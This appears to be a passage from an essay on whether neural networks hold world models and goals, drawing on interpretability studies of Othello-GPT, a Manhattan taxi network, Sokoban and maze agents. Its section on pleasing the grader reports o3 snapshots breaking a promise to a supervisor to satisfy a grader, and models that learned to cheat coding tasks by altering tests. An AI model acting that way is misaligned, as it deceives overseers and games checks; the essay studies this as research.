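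Neel Nanda, who had found the linear board in Othello-GPT, thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing. That dependence matters a great deal for the triviality argument, because a researcher who studies single neurons can't choose a convenient *φ* but can still choose a convenient description. With enough ingenuity, "iy, or do it yourself" can always be described as one job.

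In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test descriptions of neurons by prediction, as Geiger and colleagues would want. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they examined in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped the agents write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that merely listed old examples would not help agents write such passages. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are still polysemantic.

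They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, down from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number they needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron has a clear description, explaining one prediction may involve more neurons in larger models.

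Sparse autoencoders may not be an easier alternative. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's. Anthropic's researchers haven't agreed about neurons. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still treated them as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, while two posts in November defended them.

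*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) classifies neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and this addition keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Every active neuron therefore pushes the residual stream along a direction, so neurons and linear directions are less opposed than they seem. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) similarly combines the two views and expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

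Shone and Dunlap compare fine-tuned models with the originals in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that neurons help an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning has hidden. If the units that predict behaviour before fine-tuning also help explain how fine-tuning changes it, which a purpose-built *φ* would be unlikely to do, that is a good reason to call them native.

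Finding a native vehicle doesn't settle what it represents. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model deals with the password-cracking program John the Ripper and also when it deals with the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we describe it by those subjects, but it has a single function if we describe it by its effect on the output, because it promotes the token for the name "John" in both cases.

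## One coherent model or many local rules

The neuron that promotes the name "John" does one small job, and a network might consist entirely of parts like this. Local rules can produce activations from which a probe reads every square of a board or every street corner in a city, even if no part of the network models the board or the city. Accurate probes don't rule out such a network, because researchers check each reading separately.

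Suppose a visitor gets around a city with notes such as "at the church, turn left". The notes work on the usual routes, but if the visitor reaches the church from an unusual side, a left turn leads the wrong way. A map would work from any side, and it would also help with problems the notes don't cover, such as a closed bridge. Similarly, a network with a coherent world model responds alike to different histories that lead to the same situation, and it can use the same model for new tasks.

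### Impossible streets in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for coherence. It treats the world as a finite automaton, with a fixed list of states and a rule for how each token changes the state. Counting legal predictions isn't enough to test coherence, as one of the paper's examples shows. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, keeping no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions.

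Vafa and colleagues base better tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many tokens long, so a test of the next token alone can miss the difference. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network allows the continuations that distinguish the states. A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's tokens a probability above 1%.

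They applied the tests to networks that predict routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They took the start and end points from real taxi rides and generated the routes themselves, because the data didn't include them. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest".

By the usual measures the networks did very well. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of test cases. The new tests, on which a perfect score is 1, gave much worse results:

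| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes the random-walk network produced. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could account for a move. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map recovered from those routes was much closer to the real one.

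Detours also made the networks' routes less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones, the proportion of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network was much more robust, and 74% of its routes were valid even with three-quarters of its moves replaced.

Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Language models of the time also did badly on the tests when given puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 for compression.

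All these tests measure behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues define a world model by a network's internals. They argue that a look-up table could predict a game of noughts and crosses perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. Such a table would also get perfect scores for compression and distinction. A poor score is ambiguous too, because a network might contain a good map but fail to track its position on it.

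### A good map and a weak sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found such a map in the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space. For 99.6% of the intersections, these directions revealed the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

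To test whether the network used the directions, the researchers changed the taxi's apparent position. Suppose the destination is one block north of the taxi. They subtract the direction for the taxi's intersection and add the one for an intersection just west of the destination, where the right move is east. In 200 such trials, the network chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used randomly chosen intersections.

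The network had information about streets as well. When the researchers added an intersection's activation direction and then gave the network a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of the streets. TaxiGPT also has a set of activations that indicates which way the destination lies. With these switched off, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

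The impossible streets came mostly from the way TaxiGPT stores its position. It packs a direction for each of more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network may make a move that is legal there but not at the true position. The signal is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of steps in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the map-drawing test, where the destination was typically 32 moves from the start instead of 9.

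The compression test had a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which had failed the test. The activations gave the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. The errors came later, during long and unusual continuations. When the researchers moved the destinations further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still had the right position when the continuations began.

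Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the proportion of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%. It helped less with detours, where success rose from 63% to 72%, and with compression, which rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This change doesn't remove the interference from other intersections, which may account for much of the remaining error.

The 2024 conclusion is better supported for the two networks trained on shortest routes. They have a usable representation of direction, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of intersections from one network and 17% from the other. The 2024 linear probe did much better, so these figures depend partly on the method. But edits to the taxi's position also mostly failed, and the networks completed almost no rides with frequent detours chosen to mislead them. They seem to have learned directions and common routes, but not a working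 map of most of the city.

The training data mattered more than network size. A much narrower network trained on random walks made fewer illegal moves than TaxiGPT. Changing the training task also helped somewhat. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have little need to condense the past into one compact state, because they can access every earlier token. They therefore train the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues tried this on taxi routes, a probe recovered 95% of the streets instead of 82%, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56.

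### Planets, forces and ellipses

Even an accurate record may be of little use outside the task that produced it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by fine-tuning networks on small datasets. Many responses to new inputs are consistent with a few examples, so a network's guesses reveal its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to extend.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to predict forces. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted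 the rest poorly.

They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of systems, the search produced *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of four other samples produced a different wrong formula. The same search found Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

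The strange formulas mean little by themselves, since the search returns some formula for any set of bad predictions. But a network that had access to the right quantities should have made better predictions. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly on a small version of the task, though the researchers didn't tell the models that the missing numbers were forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the format of the data. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, but did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

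With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was easier to read (0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse). This makes sense, because Newton's laws give the next position from only the last two, while a longer stretch of orbit makes it easier to fit an ellipse. The network given more positions also made better long-range predictions.

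Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his model was coherent. A network that fails a test for Newton's model may therefore have a different coherent model, one that suits its training task and doesn't help much with forces. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data and relied on probes. They didn't edit the network's representation of the ellipse to see whether its predicted orbit changed.

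### Local rules that share a record

Othello-GPT is the clearest example of how local rules and a world model can fit together. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a decision tree, a short series of questions such as whether E2 is empty. With at most four questions, they could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer fairly well. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal.

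Switching off the neurons for one such pattern mainly affected moves that were legal because of it. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its previous value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when the same move was legal because of another pattern.

Local rules also help build the record of the board. Singh and colleagues cite one from earlier work: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong. If B4 and C4 hold the other player's discs but D4 is empty, the move doesn't flip them, and other parts of the network have to correct the error.

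The model uses many local rules rather than one rule that covers every square, but this is compatible with the successful edits to the board. Earlier layers build a record of who owns each disc, and pattern detectors in later layers read it. If a researcher changes E6 in the record, every detector for a line through E6 responds as if the disc had changed colour, so a change to one square can correctly alter many predictions.

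"Heuristics" is therefore a fair description of how Othello-GPT calculates, but that doesn't mean the network lacks a model of the board. An ordinary Othello program also checks one line after another. A network with eight layers can't replay sixty moves in turn, so running many small checks at once makes sense. The decision trees leave more than half of the neurons in that layer unexplained, and some may do something less local.

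Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that Othello networks don't readily use the whole board for new tasks. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 examples, and tested them on other sequences of moves. Earlier training on Othello didn't make a transformer more likely to give the same label to sequences that led to the same board. It also made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, especially boards that allowed the same next moves.

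Random labels make this a harsh test, though. A network that records the board square by square will treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar, which is helpful for most purposes but lowers its score here. On the more natural question of which player had more discs, the transformer with earlier Othello training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it.

### Marcus's case and the chess networks

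The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack world models altogether. He defines a world model as a lasting, stable representation of some part of the world that a system can update. It can be incomplete but must be trustworthy. His example from nature is an ant that tracks its location as it wanders and can then walk straight home.

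Marcus's main evidence is chess. ChatGPT could explain that a queen can't jump over a knight, but then tried that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 also made illegal moves, sometimes within the first few turns. Marcus thinks models get through the opening by imitating recorded games and make mistakes once the position is unfamiliar. Othello-GPT is the only solid counterexample he knows of.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found a similar weakness in 24 small networks they trained on chess games. They wrote an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. One network, trained on ten million random games, almost always predicted legal moves in ordinary tests, but the opponent forced it into an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in fewer than 40%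 of games against the same opponent. That rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves, which supports Marcus's suspicion about unfamiliar positions.

Balogh and Jelasity could read the board from these networks with a probe, but the board it recovered seemed to have little influence on the moves. One of their opponents tried to confuse the probe. When it got a network trained on a large dataset to make an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. However, they probed the last layer, where the prediction is nearly complete, whereas the successful Othello edits began in earlier layers. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that the networks play unreliably than that the networks never use a board.

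Marcus's examples come from 2025 or earlier. By late 2026, language models were doing long programming tasks that require keeping many files consistent, so an illegal queen move from 2025 is weak evidence about what current models can do. Flawless chess would not show that a language model has a coherent internal representation of the board either, since it can write out the position after every move or call a chess program.

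Marcus also says that nobody can point to where a language model stores its knowledge of a particular thing. Researchers can now do something close to this for TaxiGPT by finding and changing its record of the current position, which makes it a second exception to his claim, though a less reliable one than Othello-GPT. The evidence from general-purpose models is weaker. Swapping one concept for another inside Claude often failed to change its answers as expected, and CodeLlama kept no running record of the seven boxes. Marcus is probably right that such models don't maintain one reliable model of everything they discuss, but wrong to conclude that they have no world models.

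### Partial maps

People rarely have one complete map either. Someone may know the streets around their home and those around their office without knowing how the two areas connect. A commuter who leaves a station by the wrong exit can also walk confidently in the wrong direction and still know how the streets are laid out. Incoherent behaviour is therefore good evidence against a single model that covers a whole domain and serves every purpose, but weaker evidence against local models in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

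This defence can excuse too much, because if each failure only shrinks the area a model is supposed to cover, no failure can count against it. Anyone who claims that a network has a partial model should say where the model applies and what the network can do with it. TaxiGPT's map meets this requirement because it covers nearly every intersection and researchers can specify when the network is likely to lose track of its location. For the networks trained on shortest routes, the "partial map" would be little more than the routes they already handle.

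These failures give little support to ecological psychologists' view that skilled behaviour needs no inner model. Gibson explained such behaviour by arguing that the environment supplies the information. A driver without a map can see that a road is closed, but the taxi networks receive only a destination and a list of moves, and those without a good map failed as soon as detours became common.

One feature of TaxiGPT fits ecological psychology better. Its activation directions for two intersections tend to be similar if the same moves are legal at both, and this similarity depends more on shared legal moves than on distance on the map. Beckmann and colleagues call this "affordance packing". It makes illegal moves less likely when the network confuses two intersections, because a move that is legal at one is often legal at the other. In a smaller network, they also found that information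 about legal moves appeared earlier in training than precise information about position. An ecological psychologist could reasonably say that these networks organise places by what a taxi can do there. But the packing helps only when the activations indicate the wrong intersection, and it is hard to describe that error without saying what the activations represent.

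## Whether models represent goals

TaxiGPT, the network trained on random routes through Manhattan, relies on activations that indicate the direction of the destination. These activations work as a goal only if the network picks moves because they bring the taxi closer to the destination. The direction itself is a fact about the city, like the taxi's position, and a driver who wanted to avoid the destination could know it just as well.

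### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers say that beliefs and goals differ in their direction of fit. In a well-known example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective has recorded the purchase wrongly, but the shopper has bought the wrong thing. A belief is like the detective's list because it ought to change when it doesn't match the world, while a goal is like the shopping list because the world has to change to match it.

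Reading "butter" from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show whether butter is part of a goal or part of a description of the world, and a single intervention may not show this either. Suppose a robot is heading to a charging point in the east of a building. It will turn west if someone edits its map to put the charging point in the west, or if someone replaces its goal with delivering a parcel to the west door. If it then sees the real charging point, a robot with the edited map can correct the map and turn back, whereas a robot with the new goal will continue west.

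Goldstein and Levinstein quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that explains why one action reveals little about what someone believes or wants. On his definition, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Someone who walks into the rain without an umbrella may want to get wet or may think it isn't raining. To find out which, an experimenter has to change what the person believes and see what they do.

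People use "goal" to mean different things. An observer can say that a marble "wants" to reach the bottom of a bowl, and in Virgo and colleagues' account of the thermostat, the observer even decides what counts as success. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a real disposition to reach the same result from many starting points, but perhaps nothing inside it represents that result. A delivery robot with an address in its memory does represent its goal internally, and changing the address makes the same robot take different streets to a different door.

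### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find goals inside a network. Another group had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

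Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. It helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the distance along the route, although the network couldn't go through walls.

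About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, the cheese showed up as a patch of positive activations. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They then set just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value, and the network often went to the corresponding spot instead of to the real cheese.

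The control was only partial. To measure it, the researchers took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to a target. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^⅓, or about 0.76. In small mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

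Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations, but it would be safer to call them a record of where the cheese is. The edit moved the apparent cheese, much as the edits to TaxiGPT moved the apparent taxi, and left the network's tendency to approach cheese unchanged. The network sometimes failed to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese. The tendency to approach cheese must depend on how later layers use the record, and these edits don't isolate that tendency.

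### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Thinking ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that played Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its moves would do.

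They require that a planner form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both depend on moves the network has not yet made. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for the square being predicted, yet did far better than probes that used the raw board.

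When the researchers drew the readings for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples it began with a short route that was blocked, dropped it and built a longer one. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker than the rest because it consists mostly of such examples. But making the network wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, improved the average accuracy of its plans over 1,000 games.

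To see whether the plans mattered, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels that had both a short and a long solution. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares of the short route, and added the direction that started the long route to its first square. They counted a trial as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way:

| What the edit redirected | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
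|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover edits at the network's three layers. Changing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal record makes the record false, because the disc in the game doesn't change. In Sokoban, the edited arrows wrongly forecast what the network would otherwise have done, but its later moves made them true. A plan should have this direction of fit, so the experiment is better evidence of something goal-like than the maze study.

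However, the experiment changed only how the network reached its goal. The network still got the boxes onto the targets, but by a longer route. A system with a lasting goal should behave this way, but nobody has found activations that represent "boxes on targets" as the goal. The goal may exist only in the weights, as a standing disposition to make plans that put boxes on targets.

### Writing towards a rhyme

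In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a small-scale plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Activations associated with "rabbit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line, and the line then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added activations for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

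The activations for "rabbit" did more than store a word for later, because the model also had to choose the words in between to suit that ending. But a forecast could have the same effect. A model that predicts a line will end in "green" will also predict earlier words that lead there, and pre-training teaches a language model to make such predictions. Because a program adds the predicted words to the text, the forecast helps to bring about the ending it predicts. A forecast and a plan would differ if someone else wrote the next few words and made "rabbit" an unlikely ending. If the model were only forecasting, it would drop the word, but if it were planning to end on "rabbit", it would try to find another way to reach it.

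### Pleasing the grader

The best recent evidence about goals in language models comes from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what the model believed and observing what it did, which is the method Stalnaker's definition suggests.

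They fine-tuned the model on invented news articles, memos and papers that described what each party preferred, about 4,600 documents per party. None of the documents showed a model acting on those preferences. They didn't simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because it might have rejected the claim or detected a test.

In early trials the documents covered only one party, and this didn't work. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might infer that users liked it too, so its change of style revealed nothing about whom it was trying to satisfy. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and taught them opposite conflicts. In one, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at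 which the two copies use comprehensions, the gap is

Δ = ln [*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln [*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)].

Rates of 80% and 20% give a gap of about 2.8 in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means the two parties have equal influence, and a negative gap means users have more. The researchers ran the same comparison with other pairs of parties, including OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law on coding style.

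They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it nearly always identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between other parties changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some other tasks.

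In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then needed the tool to finish its work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
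|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A simple habit of finishing tasks regardless of the consequences would have produced similar rates in both copies. The late snapshot also could not have learned its response to each style rule as a separate habit, because the researchers had invented the rules. It must have had a fairly general disposition to use information about the grader to decide what to do.

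This requires an internal state that carries the information, which is the belief-like half of Stalnaker's pair. No further state has to stand for "satisfy the grader", because that goal could be a disposition built into the weights, like the bacterium's tendency to swim towards sugar. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking partly by whether a model represents its grader, but they measure only how behaviour responds to the fine-tuning. They leave open whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

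The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on thousands of documents may change more than the intended belief. But a test on other models found an effect in the same direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. On short tasks, the average difference in the use of comprehensions, in the direction the grader favoured, was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

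Some evidence also comes from inside language models. Højmark and colleagues summarise two reports that Anthropic published in 2026. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones. When the researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore affects what the model does, but like the cheese channels, it may represent something the model responds to, while the tendency to respond is located elsewhere.

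### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Many discussions of AI assume that a system has what Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk, calls a "goal slot", a component that holds the system's goal. If someone replaced that goal, the rest of the system would pursue the new one just as well. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) call the underlying position goal realism, the view that goals are more basic than behaviour and explain it. They defend goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may find it useful to summarise these as a goal.

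One of their arguments against a goal slot is that a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its present goal doesn't need. This is a good argument about a network that only does one job, but language-model agents do thousands, and much of what they pursue comes from the prompt. A user's instruction works rather like the delivery robot's address, since changing it makes the same network pursue a different goal. In that sense these agents do have a goal slot, though part of it is in the text they read.

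Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system may not be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think that as the number of plans grows, the program would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the room forever and never operate, rather than get better at avoiding lawsuits. If they are right, someone who found the classifier and concluded that the system's goal was to avoid lawsuits would predict its behaviour badly. Researchers who find an objective inside a network therefore also have to show what the whole system does with it, as Bush's team did for plans.

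Their argument from evolution is less convincing, because a goal can be real without being precise. They start from Hutto and Myin's difficulty about toads and insects, and conclude that there is no precise inner goal for selection to produce. But new situations can make a goal more definite. Training gave the maze network little reason to distinguish the cheese from the top-right corner. When the cheese was moved away from the corner, the network turned out to have learned to pursue both to some degree.

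Belrose and Pope add that a goal can't change unless the system's behaviour would change in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. This doesn't follow. A lock's combination can't change without a change in which numbers open it, but the discs inside still explain why those numbers work. Belrose and Pope admit in a footnote that their argument isn't conclusive, because one could reduce goals directly to brain states.

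Carlsmith replied that represented goals plainly help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and have some idea of how the ticket will help. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett objected that one can think AI systems will robustly pursue goals without accepting a strong form of goal realism. Belrose answered that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems "will be well-described as having goals".

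The remaining disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest, and it may be resolved differently for different networks. Goal reductionism fits the maze network well, because three distances predict fairly well whether it will seek the cheese or the corner. It fits the Sokoban network less well, because an internal state determines which of two routes that network takes. The late snapshot of o3 is in between. Its behaviour is far more systematic than a collection of habits, but nobody has found a part of it that represents the goal.

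### Stable dispositions and goals of one's own

Goldstein and Levinstein use stability to test whether a language model has desires. According to interpretationism, which they associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote. A language model therefore has desires only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require internal states that play the right part in producing behaviour, which means those states must guide behaviour consistently.

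Coding agents seem to do well on this test. They break a task into parts, run their code, and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from different stages of training and from the prompt. The first two seem less serious than the third, because an employee can pursue a goal someone else has set, and a person with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea.

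They consider instability the most serious threat, because a slight change in a prompt can change what a model does. One response is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that a session playing chess has the goal of winning, and a session writing a poem has a different goal. Another is that the varied outputs serve a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. The experiments on o3 offer some support for a version of this idea in which the goal is pleasing the grader. Two copies of the late snapshot behaved in opposite ways, and a tendency to please the grader explains both. But this tendency was stronger in some tasks than in others and may be weaker in models that have had safety training.

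Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude that the evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive. They expect representationalists to get a clearer answer in time, because researchers can inspect every activation in a network. That seems right for plans, which researchers have found in particular activations, but it may be too hopeful for goals if these consist of dispositions spread over the weights.

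Enactivists such as Barandiaran and Almendros hold instead that a system has goals of its own only if it keeps itself in existence through its own activity, and that a language model's goals come from other people. The late snapshot of o3 complicates the second claim. Its developers built the grader, but they didn't ask the model to put the grader's approval above keeping a promise. That tendency arose as a side effect of training, so nobody gave it to the model as a goal. An enactivist can still say that the goal isn't the model's own, because nothing happens to the model if it doesn't get the grader's approval.

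The enactivist condition concerns whose goal it is, which is a separate question from whether anything inside the system represents the goal. A bacterium meets the condition because it will die without food, but it may have no internal state that represents getting food. The Sokoban network has plans that researchers can read and rewrite, but it doesn't meet the condition because it has nothing to lose if a box gets stuck in a corner.

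## Which findings would decide between the views

Editing the Sokoban network's activations could not show whether a system with nothing to lose can have a goal. Much of the wider dispute is easier to test, because people who disagree about representation should expect different experimental results. The table compares three positions. Representationalists think a network succeeds because some of its states stand for things in the world. Ecological theorists explain its success by what it can pick up from its prompt, files and tools. Deflationists describe its states as having content for as long as that helps them predict what the network will do. The last two groups developed their views mainly for animals and people, so their columns extend those views to networks.

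| Test | A representationalist expects | An ecological theorist expects | A deflationist expects | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace an error to a state that is wrong about its target, then correct the state | The output improves | Most errors come from missing or misleading input, so the correction rarely helps | The output may improve, and "wrong" is a useful description of the state | Only in small cases |
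| Find a variable on familiar inputs and use it to predict behaviour on new ones | It still predicts | It predicts while the new inputs offer the same cues | Labels that stop predicting lose their use | Yes, on five kinds of task |
| Ask about something the current input doesn't state | The answer depends on an internal record | The network searches earlier text, or fails | Either result | Yes, with mixed results |
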